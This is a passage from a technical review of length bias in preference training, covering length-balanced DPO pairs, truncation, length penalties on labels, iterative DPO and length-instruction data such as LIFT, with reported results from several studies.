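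Zhang and colleagues apply the rule to small proxy reward models that help select the DPO pairs, not to the DPO pairs themselves. Each pair has a label for one aspect of quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. The reward models estimate whether the other aspects agree with that label, and DPO trains on the pairs with the most agreement. The reward models' loss also penalizes length. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the balanced sampling and the penalty, the selection strongly favored pairs with much longer chosen answers, and the final model was worse. A rival method that selected pairs with a single ordinary reward model had the same bias.

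Because that test removed both corrections at once, it doesn't isolate the effect of balanced sampling. In a separate test with a Qwen2.5 model, setting only the penalty to zero lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval from 13.8% to 11.7%, so part of the benefit came from the penalty. A filter meant to pick good pairs can add length skew, so developers should measure the skew and balance the pairs after all other filtering.

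### Truncating both answers

Truncation keeps every pair and shortens the answers. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on only the first part of both answers in each pair. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Training on the Skywork dataset gave 75.9% accuracy with full answers, 76.4% with the first 40% of the tokens and 69.9% with the first 25%. With training data from the RLHFlow project, accuracy rose from 66.0% with full answers to 72.2% with the first half. They report that DPO on truncated pairs also matches or beats DPO on full ones, and infer that most of what separates good answers from bad ones lies near the start.

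Cutting both answers to the same percentage does not balance their lengths. At 40%, answers of 300 and 100 tokens become 120 and 40, so the difference falls from 200 to 80 tokens, but one answer is still three times as long as the other. In the example with fixed changes per token, the gaps of 1.3 and −0.1 shrink to 0.52 and −0.04, as they would if β were 0.4 times as large.

Cutting the longer answer to the length of the shorter one makes both sums cover the same number of tokens. At 100 tokens each, the gap is 0.3 whichever answer was originally longer. SamPO, the modified loss that Lu and colleagues propose, also compares equal numbers of tokens, but it samples them from the whole answer.

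Truncation can remove the passage that decided the comparison, because raters judged the full answers. It can also distort what the model learns about when to stop. Each answer ends with a special token, which truncation removes from the longer answer but leaves in the shorter one. DPO then raises the probability of stopping when the shorter answer won and lowers it when the shorter answer lost. In a dataset where the shorter answer usually lost, training would discourage stopping more often than encourage it. Removing the token from both answers avoids this, but the pairs then give no direct evidence about when to stop. Qi and colleagues themselves warn that training on openings may improve scores while moving the model further from what people value.

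### What balancing did to reward models

Singhal and colleagues ran the most direct test of bin matching, but they used reward models and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method, rather than DPO. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD, and measured each model's accuracy on held-out pairs and the correlation of its scores with length.

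They also tried two changes that don't measure length directly. One kept only the roughly half of pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, because its confident predictions mostly followed length. The other, random pairing, added 25% more pairs. Each new pair used a prompt's rejected answer as the winner and a chosen answer to some other prompt as the loser. The table gives accuracy first and the correlation with length second.

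| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Original plus random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack Exchange, but accuracy fell by seven to nine points on every dataset. On WebGPT, the balanced model was barely more accurate than chance. The smaller training set probably explains little of the drop. WebGPT has the smallest skew of the three datasets, so balancing needed to discard little more than 11% of its pairs, yet its model lost the most accuracy. The original model had probably learned little besides length. The test set may also explain part of the drop, since a model that favored length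 would gain accuracy that a balanced model could not if the held-out pairs kept their skew.

The correlation barely changed on RLCD, which Singhal and colleagues interpret as a sign that the bias there is harder to eliminate. But RLCD's rejected answers are deliberately unhelpful and so tend to be shorter. A reward model that measured helpfulness correctly would score longer answers higher even if length itself had no effect. The correlation between score and length cannot distinguish these explanations.

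Random pairing was the only change that kept accuracy intact, and it cut the correlation with length by a third to a half. To rank the new pairs correctly, a reward model has to check whether an answer fits its prompt, which it cannot tell from length. The new winners are answers that lost their original comparisons, so they are shorter on average than the new losers, and the added pairs slightly favor shorter answers.

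Singhal and colleagues then trained language models against these reward models with PPO. A panel of language-model judges compared these models' answers with those from PPO on the original reward model. The table gives the average length in tokens and the win rate in that comparison.

| Reward model trained on | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PPO (starting model) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
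| Original pairs | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Length-balanced pairs | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |
| Original plus random pairing | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

The best result for balancing is on Stack Exchange, where the model wrote much shorter answers and the judges still preferred them. Such judges usually favor long answers, so this win is more convincing than usual. However, the experiment limited answers to 256 tokens, and the answers from standard PPO reached that limit. Many of them probably stopped mid-sentence, which may have lost them votes. On RLCD, the answers were only slightly shorter than with the original pairs, and the judges liked them less.

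Balancing also did not keep answers at their original length. On Stack Exchange, they fell from 203 tokens to 148, well below the starting model's length. A lower correlation with length did not reliably produce shorter answers either. Random pairing cut the RLCD correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but the resulting answers were longer than those from the original reward model. Developers therefore have to measure the length of the trained model's answers, since neither the balance of the data nor the reward model's scores predict it.

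The results may not carry over to DPO, where length also enters through the token sums. Matching the histogram of length differences does not remove those sums from any pair. Singhal and colleagues ran DPO on the three original datasets, and it lengthened answers from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. They did not repeat those runs on balanced pairs.

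### What DPO did with long and short winners

The closest evidence for DPO comes from Lu and colleagues, who sorted UltraFeedback pairs by length into two sets of 27,000 without balancing them. Average accuracy fell sharply after training on the set with short preferred responses. The scores on the separate tests, in percent, show where accuracy fell and include a run on the full dataset of about 61,000 pairs.

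| Test | Before DPO | Long winners only | Short winners only | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40.6 | 41.2 | 34.5 | 42.6 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 37.2 | 37.9 | 6.0 | 43.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.4 | 81.3 | 77.1 | 81.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 55.5 | 55.9 | 54.9 | 55.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 33.8 | 38.7 | 30.5 | 35.9 |
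| Average | 49.7 | 51.0 | 40.6 | 52.0 |

The damage was worst on IFEval and GSM8K, where the model writes out its answer, and slight on MMLU, where it picks from a list. The token sums suggest that this is because training mostly lowers the probability of long, ordinary text when every chosen answer is the shorter one.

Short winners did not cause this harm in the full dataset, which gave the best average of all. If the two subsets came from those 61,000 pairs, at least 44% of the full dataset's pairs were short winners. The full run used more than twice as much data, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that the collapse came from training only on short winners, which is a reason not to overcorrect when balancing length.

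If the chosen answer was shorter in at least 27,000 of the 61,000 pairs, it was longer in at most 56% of them, so the dataset was already close to balanced by direction. DPO on this dataset still made the model's answers about 40% longer. The longer chosen answers may have been longer by a wide margin, in which case bin matching would have removed more of the skew than the counts suggest. Otherwise, the growth came largely from other sources, such as the token sums, which filtering by direction does not address.

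None of these experiments trains DPO on the same pairs before and after balancing, so the effect of balancing on a DPO model's answer length can only be inferred. A clean test would need three runs: one on all the pairs, one on the balanced subset, and one on a random subset of the same size. The random subset would separate the effect of balancing from that of having less data.

### The cost of discarded pairs

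Dropping pairs at random seems to do little harm. Zhang and colleagues used random subsets as a baseline for their selection method. With Llama-3.1-8B, DPO on a random 30% of 63,452 UltraFeedback pairs gave a win rate of 14.7% on AlpacaEval, against 15.2% for DPO on all of them. The length-controlled win rates were 19.6% and 21.1%, respectively. With Qwen2.5-7B, the random subset did as well as the full data on both measures. Each pair's label reflected one randomly assigned aspect of quality, so the labels were noisy and extra pairs may have helped less than usual. A set of 3,200 pairs is much smaller, so dropping 811 of them could hurt more.

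But length balancing removes only pairs with long chosen answers, which may include many of the best answers, and the quality of the chosen answers matters a great deal in DPO. Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model and built pairs of controlled quality. When the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen answer from second-worst to best raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was always the best, replacing the worst rejected answer with the second-best lowered the win rate only to 33.6%.

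In a further test, widening the quality gap by swapping in other rejected answers while keeping the chosen answers fixed added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Better chosen answers with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points. The main loss from discarding a pair is therefore its chosen answer. If the long chosen answers are better than the short ones on average, dropping 43% of them lowers the average quality of what remains, which may do more harm than having fewer pairs.

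Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO gives no direct signal to raise the probability of a good answer that never appears in the data. The proof treats each answer separately, but a real model generalizes between similar answers, so losing one good long answer from the data matters less than losing nearly all of them. Strict bin matching might remove almost that many on prompts that call for detail.

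A reward model supplied the quality rankings, and reward models often score longer answers higher, so some of the apparent benefit of good chosen answers may come from their length. The length-controlled win rate only partly offsets this.

If a quality score is available, a developer can keep the pairs with the best chosen answers in each bin. The number of pairs per bin is fixed in advance, so this selection cannot make the length differences asymmetric, unlike a quality filter applied to the whole dataset. It can still favor pairs in which both answers are long, so it is worth plotting the chosen and rejected lengths separately again afterwards. A good long answer whose pair is dropped could also be kept by building a new pair with a different rejected answer.

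## Relabelling or regenerating pairs to balance length

When a developer's own model writes the answers, the developer can balance the pairs by length without discarding any. The model can write many answers to each prompt, and another model can score them cheaply, so the developer can relabel a pair that would add to the length skew or replace one of its answers. However, the labels then depend on the scoring model, which may itself favor long answers.

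### Why repeated rounds compound the skew

Developers often run DPO in rounds. In each round, the current model answers a set of prompts, a labeller marks the better and worse answers, and DPO trains the model on the new pairs. The labels can come from a separate reward model, a language model judge, or the model's own implicit reward.

If the labeller favours longer answers, the first round makes the model's answers longer. The second round samples from this model, and the labeller again picks the longest answers. Each round usually takes the latest model as its reference, so β limits how far the model moves within a round but does not bring its answers back to their original length.

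*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured this growth on AlpacaEval prompts. Its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 901 characters per answer before preference training and 1,409 after DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Four more rounds on the model's own answers raised the average to 1,709 characters when a separate reward model labelled the pairs, and to 2,412 when the implicit reward did. The reward-model run used a smaller β, which tends to lengthen answers, so the difference due to the labeller may be even larger.

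### A length penalty on the labels

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, remove the length skew while labelling. They start from Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers and the implicit reward scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. In the first round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

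The UltraFeedback pairs Zephyr learned from are almost symmetric in length, so their labels alone do not easily explain such a gap. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens and tends to grow with length for answers the model itself samples, which may explain much of the gap. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored of 16 answers also widens it, since a labeller that favours longer answers will often pair one of the longest with one of the shortest.

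Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a fixed amount from the implicit reward for each character in the answer:

$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here *r̂* is the implicit reward, |*y*| is the length in characters and α is the strength of the penalty. They choose α with a search that needs no training:

1. Pick a value of α and recompute the penalized reward of every answer.
2. For each prompt, take the answers with the highest and lowest penalized rewards as the new pair.
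3. Calculate the mean length of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected ones.
4. Repeat with other values of α until this mean is as close to zero as possible.

The search gave α = 0.023, which moved the mean difference from 1,031 characters to −21. DPO then trains on the new pairs with its ordinary loss.

In the following invented pair, the penalty reverses the label.

| | Longer answer | Shorter answer |
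|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Implicit reward | 41.0 | 30.0 |
| Penalty (0.023 per character) | 55.2 | 36.8 |
| Penalized reward | −14.2 | −6.8 |

The longer answer's reward is higher by 11 before the penalty, but the penalty for its extra 800 characters is 18.4, so the shorter answer becomes the preferred one. A lead of 11 offsets the penalty for at most 478 extra characters, so the longer answer would have kept its label if it had been only 400 characters longer. The value 0.023 applies only to this setup, because the scale of the implicit reward depends on β and on how far the model has moved from its reference.

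### What the penalty did to the trained model

Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr for one round with no penalty, with the penalty from the search, and with twice that penalty. They tried each setting on the newly generated pairs alone and on an even mix of new pairs and original UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives results on AlpacaEval, where the starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% and a raw win rate of 10.7%.

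| Training pairs | α | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New only | 0 | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| New only | 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| New only | 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |
| Half new, half original | 0 | 15.9% | 19.1% | 2,600 |
| Half new, half original | 0.023 | 19.0% | 17.7% | 1,848 |
| Half new, half original | 0.046 | 14.9% | 10.8% | 1,185 |

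With new pairs only, the balancing penalty shortened answers by 18% and improved both win rates. R-DPO, Park and colleagues' loss with a length penalty, produced answers of similar length (2,030 characters) when trained on the unpenalized pairs, but its length-controlled win rate was only 16.0%.

Doubling the penalty overcorrected, shrinking answers to 876 characters and lowering the raw win rate below that of the starting model. Judge bias toward long answers would explain part of this drop, but the length-controlled win rate also fell, from 18.9% to 14.4%, so the answers probably lost content as well as words. Mixing in original pairs made the answers shrink less but did not restore the win rate.

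The search guards against this only on average, and a single value of α penalizes length at the same rate for a recipe and a one-line fact. A developer could run the search separately for each prompt type if each type has enough prompts.

### Fitting the length effect in the reward model

A fixed penalty per character also assumes that the labeller's preference for length grows linearly. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a reward model trained on Anthropic's dialogues by fitting a small network to predict the reward from an answer's token count alone. The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in places sloped slightly downwards.

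No single per-token penalty fits such a curve. If the reward rises by 2 over the first 100 tokens and then stays flat, a penalty of 0.02 per token cancels the effect of length for a 100-token answer. A 400-token answer would gain 2 from its length but lose 8 to the penalty, so the bias towards long answers would become a bias against them.

Zhao and colleagues continue training the reward model instead of subtracting the fitted curve from the reward. They train it to rank the human-labelled pairs correctly while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. They alternate between the two models, training each for eight steps, so that the small network can learn whatever length effect remains.

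After correction, a Qwen2.5-7B reward model's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on test pairs with a longer chosen answer and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs with a longer rejected answer. Overall accuracy hardly changed (70.1% against 69.8%). The effect was larger with Gemma2-9B. On pairs with a longer rejected answer, the ordinary model was right only 47.6% of the time, which is below chance, and the corrected model was right 66.4% of the time.

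They then replaced the human labels on 8,000 other pairs with the reward model's labels and ran DPO. For comparison, they relabelled the same pairs with an ordinary reward model, one that subtracts a fixed amount per token, and ODIN, a reward model that has separate outputs for length and quality. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the length-controlled win rate against the model before DPO.

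| Labeller | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 254, 58.6% | 267, 57.4% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 227, 57.7% | 250, 57.8% |
| ODIN | 244, 58.9% | 214, 58.0% |
| Fitted length effect | 174, 62.2% | 189, 59.5% |

The fitted version gave the shortest answers and the highest win rates for both models, although its lead with Gemma was small. The method treats any correlation between length and reward as an error, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer detailed answers.

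### Preserving the mix of preferences across rounds

Kim and colleagues see length bias as one symptom of a broader problem. A single label per pair does not record why an answer won, so the most common reason displaces the others over several rounds of training. Their method, Preference Feature Preservation, records the reasons and keeps their proportions fixed.

First, GPT-4o reads the 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs and infers what decided each one, picking one of five options in each of five areas, which are style, tone, harmlessness, the reader's background knowledge and informativeness. The style options include conciseness and vividness. Small classifiers then learn to predict these features from the prompt alone. They predict common features too often, so a further step adjusts their predictions towards the original proportions. For example, GPT-4o picked depth, an informativeness option,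 for 65% of the original pairs. The classifier picked it for 82% of prompts, and the adjustment reduced this to 61%.

For each new prompt, GPT-4o turns the assigned features into two system prompts, instructions that the model reads before the user's request. The model writes one answer under each. The implicit reward, computed with one of the two system prompts in place, labels each pair for DPO training.

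The table compares this method with three versions of iterative DPO, all after four rounds. The iterative runs started from the model that wrote 1,409 characters per answer. Preference Feature Preservation started from a model whose first DPO run also used system prompts.

| Method | Characters before the rounds | Characters after four rounds | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 1,409 | 1,709 | 13.1% |
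| With a length penalty on the labels | 1,409 | 1,689 | 12.2% |
| With R-DPO | 1,409 | 1,613 | 13.1% |
| Preference Feature Preservation | 1,135 | 1,187 | 15.2% |

More than half of the final difference in length between the first and last rows existed before the rounds began. The rounds added 300 characters without the method and 52 with it, so the method also slowed the growth.

Answers probably stayed short mostly because of the system prompts, and preserving the proportions seems to have had little effect on length. When Kim and colleagues assigned features at random, answers averaged 1,211 characters, almost the same as with the full method, though the win rate was only 11.6%. When a pair is labelled under a stated preference, DPO can link the longer answer's win to that preference, so it is less likely to train the model to write at length everywhere.

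Kim and colleagues' weak result for the length penalty conflicts with what Chen and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues tried three strengths and kept the one that gave the shortest answers after a round of training. Answers averaged 1,406, 1,414 and 1,433 characters, compared with 1,418 without a penalty. The strongest penalty gave the longest answers, but differences this small may be noise. Chen and colleagues set the penalty based on the length gap in the labels and could choose among 16 answers per prompt, while Kim and colleagues had two. With only two answers, a penalty can swap the label but cannot produce a better-matched pair.

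### Labelling by which model wrote the answer

In a larger experiment than the one with bold headings, Geng and colleagues labelled answers by which model wrote them, so the labels could not reward length directly. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the chosen answer to each of about 265,000 prompts, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote the rejected one. This rule assumes that the larger model usually answers better.

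To test the size-based rule, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the same pairs, and the two sets of labels agreed on 80.5% of them. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4 over 11 benchmarks when trained on the size-based labels and 62.9 when trained on GPT-4o's. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on the size-based labels wrote answers about 200 characters shorter. Both runs used the same answer pairs, so the difference in length presumably comes from the fifth of the pairs where the labels disagreed. Geng and colleagues attribute it to GPT-4o's preference for longer answers.

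Labelling by model size does not guarantee balanced lengths either. The chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. With Llama models of 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, the same recipe gave averages of 779 and 1,041. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smaller models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. If so, the chosen answer may be longer in most pairs despite the lower average, since the larger Qwen model often gave more detail on factual questions and wrote out its reasoning where the smaller one gave only an answer. A developer who uses this rule should remove answers that hit the length limit and then check the median length difference.

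### Preferring the shorter correct answer

Some developers deliberately skew the labels towards short answers when training reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each mathematics question 16 times and kept only the questions it got right every time. They labelled the shortest answer as chosen and the longest as rejected. Because all the answers were correct, the labels never favored a wrong one.

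Plain DPO on about 800 such pairs cut the average answer on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 4,223 tokens to 2,823. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.2% to 92.0%.

Without the filter, a short wrong answer could be chosen over a long correct one. The longest of the 16 answers were the least accurate, which reduced this risk here. Open-ended questions have no answer key, so a developer cannot filter the answers this way.

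Even correct labels can teach a model to stop too early on harder problems. Hong and colleagues designed a loss to shorten answers further. With this loss, the same model's answers on AIME 2024, a harder competition, fell from 13,411 tokens to 6,892, and its accuracy fell from 51.5% to 48.8%. That is 13 fewer correct answers out of 480, which could be chance, and a smaller model's accuracy rose slightly.

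### Errors from the labelling model

Correcting for length doesn't fix the labeller's other mistakes. On 500 pairs, the implicit reward that Chen and colleagues used agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. GPT-4o is also an imperfect standard, since training on its labels made answers longer in the test by Geng and colleagues.

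Repeated rounds may compound these mistakes much as they compound length. Despite the length penalty, the length-controlled win rate fell in a third round from 20.7% to 14.0% for Zephyr and from 27.6% to 20.6% for a Llama 3 model. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed. Mixing in original UltraFeedback pairs helped in the first two rounds. The best share of original pairs was half for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama 3, whose own answers were better.

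Balanced labels also do not guarantee that answers stay the same length. When Zephyr scored its own answers from 0 to 5, the best penalty found was zero. But after one round of training on those labels, its raw win rate rose from 10.7% to 17.8%, while its length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 15.4%. A raw rate above the length-controlled one usually means that the answers are longer than the baseline's, so Zephyr's answers had probably grown.

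Labelling the larger model's answer as the better one fails wherever the larger model is worse. Prompts designed to defeat refusals get harmful answers more easily from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model than from the 1.5-billion-parameter one. After DPO on pairs that preferred the 3-billion-parameter model's answers to the smaller model's, the trained model's average score for resisting such prompts fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The training prompts probably caused part of that drop, because training on GPT-4o's labels for stronger models' answers to nearly the same prompts also lowered the score, to 79.1. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers were preferred to a half-billion-parameter model's, the score was 89.2.

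## Building pairs that state a length limit

Balancing a dataset by length, whether by dropping pairs or relabelling them, assumes there is a right length. Many prompts have none, as the Coco Gauff example showed, so *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes adding a length limit to the prompt. A sentence such as "The answer should be 300 words or less" specifies what the user wants and gives a rater a clear reason to reject a longer answer.

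*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* proposes instead that a reward model learn how much length matters for each kind of question. This helps when the question indicates how long the answer should be, but not when two users ask the same question and want different amounts of detail.

Some developers already gave models length instructions. Claude 3's system prompt, for example, asked for concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex ones. But *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* found no systematic tests of such prompts and few length instructions in the preference data that companies had released. Its method, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), creates length instructions automatically from ordinary preference pairs.

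### The construction rule

LIFT puts one fixed sentence before the original prompt: "Answer the following instruction using N words or less." The number N comes from the word counts of the two answers in the pair:

1. Discard the pair if the two counts differ by fewer than 10 words.
2. Make a copy of the pair with a limit 10 words above the longer answer. Both answers meet this non-binding limit, so the labels stay the same.
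3. Make a second copy with a limit drawn at random between the two counts. The longer answer breaks this binding limit and becomes the rejected one, whatever the raters thought of it.

DPO then trains on both kinds of copy and the original pairs. The table applies the rule to two pairs, each with a 180-word answer, a 90-word answer and a binding limit of 130 words.

| Raters preferred | Limit | Answers that meet it | New winner | Labels |
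|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 words | 190 | Both | 180 words | Kept |
| 180 words | 130 | 90 words only | 90 words | Reversed |
| 90 words | 190 | Both | 90 words | Kept |
| 90 words | 130 | 90 words only | 90 words | Kept |

The labels reverse only when the raters preferred the longer answer and the limit is binding.

The random draw includes both ends of the range, so the limit can come out at exactly 180. The 180-word answer then meets the limit but is still labeled the loser. This error affects one of the 91 possible limits here, but one of 11 when the answers differ by only 10 words. A limit of 178 is also awkward, because the answer that the raters preferred loses for two extra words. Treating the limit as absolute keeps the labels simple, but few readers would be so strict. A developer could discard pairs whose answers differ by fewer than 10 words, then stop the draw 10 words short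 of the longer answer.

### How many labels reverse

The rule discards 223 near-ties from the 3,200 OpenAssistant pairs. The remaining 2,977 pairs are each used to make two copies, giving 5,954 length-instructed pairs, as *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports.

The paper's count of reversed labels doesn't follow from the rule. The label should reverse once for every pair whose chosen answer is longer, giving 1,894 reversals. The paper and its 2025 published version both give 1,083, but that is the number of pairs whose chosen answer is shorter, and those labels never reverse.

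The sentence about reversals probably uses the wrong figure, though the paper may instead have swapped its two counts. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) built pairs from the same dataset in the same way and found the chosen answer longer in 59.78% of its test pairs, which is close to 1,894 out of 3,200 (59.2%) and far from 1,083 out of 3,200 (33.8%).

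The difference matters because each reversal marks the answer raters liked less as chosen. Under the rule, this happens in 32% of the length-instructed pairs, not the 18% the paper's figure implies. The harm is probably limited in OpenAssistant, because annotators ranked the rejected answer second. In a dataset that pairs the best of several answers with the worst, reversals would teach the model to prefer poor answers whenever they are short.

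Another way to build such a pair is to have a model shorten the better answer until it fits the limit, then mark the short version as chosen and the original as rejected. Cai and colleagues made test pairs in a similar way. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers at different lengths, then checked that the meaning had not changed. Shortening answers takes more work than relabelling, and the shortened versions need the same check.

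### What the mixture contains

The table counts which answer wins in LIFT's training data, leaving out the near-ties.

| Pairs | Longer answer wins | Shorter answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no limit | 1,894 | 1,083 |
| Non-binding limit | 1,894 | 1,083 |
| Binding limit | 0 | 2,977 |
| Total | 3,788 | 5,143 |

Over the whole mixture, the longer answer wins only 42% of the time, a mild skew toward short answers. But among the pairs without a limit, it wins 64% of the time, as before. The model could learn to write briefly when the prompt includes the added sentence and at length otherwise. A developer who mixes in length-instructed pairs should therefore measure the skew separately for prompts with and without a limit.

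### What the non-binding limits add

When the limit is binding, the shorter answer is always preferred, so the model could rank every such pair correctly by choosing the shorter answer whenever a limit is stated, without using the number. The non-binding pairs make this shortcut less accurate. On the 5,954 length-instructed pairs, always preferring the shorter answer is right 4,060 times (68%). Preferring the longer answer when both fit, and the shorter one otherwise, is right 4,871 times (82%). To gain those 14 points, the model must compare the limit with the lengths of the answers.

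A pair with a non-binding limit teaches the model nothing about limits by itself, but it is useful as a contrast to the binding pair made from the same answers. Cai and colleagues doubt that non-binding limits are useful, because the model may learn to ignore the sentence stating the limit if it changes nothing when both answers fit. They regard the binding pairs as the part that teaches a model to keep to limits.

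The non-binding pairs also supply long winners. The winners in the binding half of LIFT are all short, and Lu and colleagues found that DPO on short winners alone badly damaged a model's accuracy.

LIFT sets every non-binding limit exactly 10 words above the length of the longer answer. The longer answer wins in 1,894 of the 2,977 non-binding pairs, so in those pairs the winner ends just under the limit. A model could learn from this to write up to the limit, even when a question needs only 40 words. Setting some non-binding limits at two or three times the length of the longer answer would give the model more evidence that the limit is only a maximum.

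The rule never sets a limit that both answers exceed. A user who asks for 70 words will probably prefer 90 to 180, but the data contains no such comparison. Early in training, a model that overshoots every tight limit might learn from pairs in which the preferred answer exceeds the limit by less.

### Range and unit

LIFT takes its length limits from the answers in the dataset, so the answer lengths determine the range of limits. Most of the training limits fall between 50 and 300 words, so few are as short as a 20-word caption or as long as a 2,000-word essay. A developer can include shorter limits by adding pairs with brief answers or by having a model shorten existing answers.

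A maximum length is less useful for very long outputs. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested how well models follow length instructions for outputs of up to 32,000 words, and found that almost none reached the maximum output length their vendors claimed. A limit of 20,000 words would seldom constrain such models. Users who want very long texts need a minimum or a target length.

A limit in words suits users, but programs count words differently than readers do. The program used for LIFT splits contractions, so it counts "I'd" as two words. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* shows an answer that begins "Yes, I'd be happy to help" and gives its length as 12 words, though a reader would count 11. This error is harmless for a maximum, because an answer within the limit by the program's count is also within it by the reader's count. For a minimum, an answer that passes the program's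 count may be a few words short by the reader's.

The rule would work equally well for sentence limits or for character limits, which matter for text messages and small screens. The 2025 version reports that training on word limits also improved compliance with sentence limits, so a developer may not need separate pairs for every unit.

### Minimum and exact lengths

The first version of LIFT covered only maximum limits. The 2025 version also covers "at least" instructions, and Cai and colleagues add the wording "or more" and call the combined data LIFT-plus. A binding minimum, like a binding maximum, falls between the two lengths, but the longer answer wins. The labels therefore reverse when the raters preferred the shorter answer. That would happen 1,083 times in the OpenAssistant data, so the disputed figure would be correct for minimum limits.

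If a developer added both kinds of minimum pair to LIFT's data in the same numbers, the longer answer would win 8,659 times and the shorter one 6,226 times, so the longer answer would again win most pairs (58%). The model could no longer treat every length instruction as "be brief" and would have to distinguish "or less" from "or more". It still wouldn't need the number in the binding pairs, so the non-binding pairs remain useful.

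Exact targets fit preference pairs less well. With a target of 130 words, the 90-word answer misses by 40 and the 180-word answer by 50. The 90-word answer would win, and DPO would make the model more likely to write an answer that is 31% too short. *LARFT* (2026) avoids this by using reinforcement learning instead of pairs. It gives each answer a reward between 0 and 1, based on the gap between its word count and the target, as a proportion of the target. The reward reflects how close each answer came, whereas a pair records only which answer came closer. A developer using pairs for exact targets should first generate answers close to the target.

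### One template or many

Stating the limit in one fixed sentence is easy and makes the length-instructed pairs uniform, but the model may learn to respond only to that sentence. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* originally listed the fixed template as a limitation. Its 2025 version reports fewer violations on limits phrased in other ways that users might choose, so training on the template seems to generalize at least partly. Drawing at random from a few dozen paraphrases, and sometimes placing the limit after the request, would take almost no extra work.

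People can also write the pairs by hand. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) used annotators to build and label DPO pairs for instruction constraints, and names length control as a representative success. Hand-built pairs can include phrasing and combinations of constraints that a template misses, but each pair costs far more.

A prompt can also state the length more loosely, with words such as "concise" or "detailed". Kim and colleagues' system prompts already express style preferences. Cai and colleagues note that current models follow such words fairly well but often fail to keep to numerical limits, so extra training data has more room to help with numerical limits.

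### Comparing prompts instead of answers

In the pairs so far, two answers compete for the same prompt. Cai and colleagues reverse this arrangement and compare two prompts for the same answer. They call the approach response-conditioned modelling. It makes two new comparisons from each original pair:

- For the chosen answer, they add a limit that the answer breaks. The answer should score higher with the plain prompt than with the limited one.
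- For the rejected answer, they add a limit that the answer meets. The answer should score higher with the limited prompt than with the plain one.

In the example with a preferred answer of 180 words and a rejected one of 90, both limits could be 120 words. The 180-word answer then scores higher without the limit, and the 90-word answer scores higher with it. If *x* is the plain prompt, *x*₁ the prompt with the broken limit and *x*₂ the prompt with the limit that the answer meets, the two probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model are

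$$P(x \succ x_1 \mid y_w) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x_1,y_w)\big), \qquad P(x_2 \succ x \mid y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x_2,y_l) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Both sides of each comparison contain the same answer, so neither can win by having a longer answer. The prompt with the length limit wins one comparison and loses the other, so the presence of a limit alone doesn't predict which side wins.

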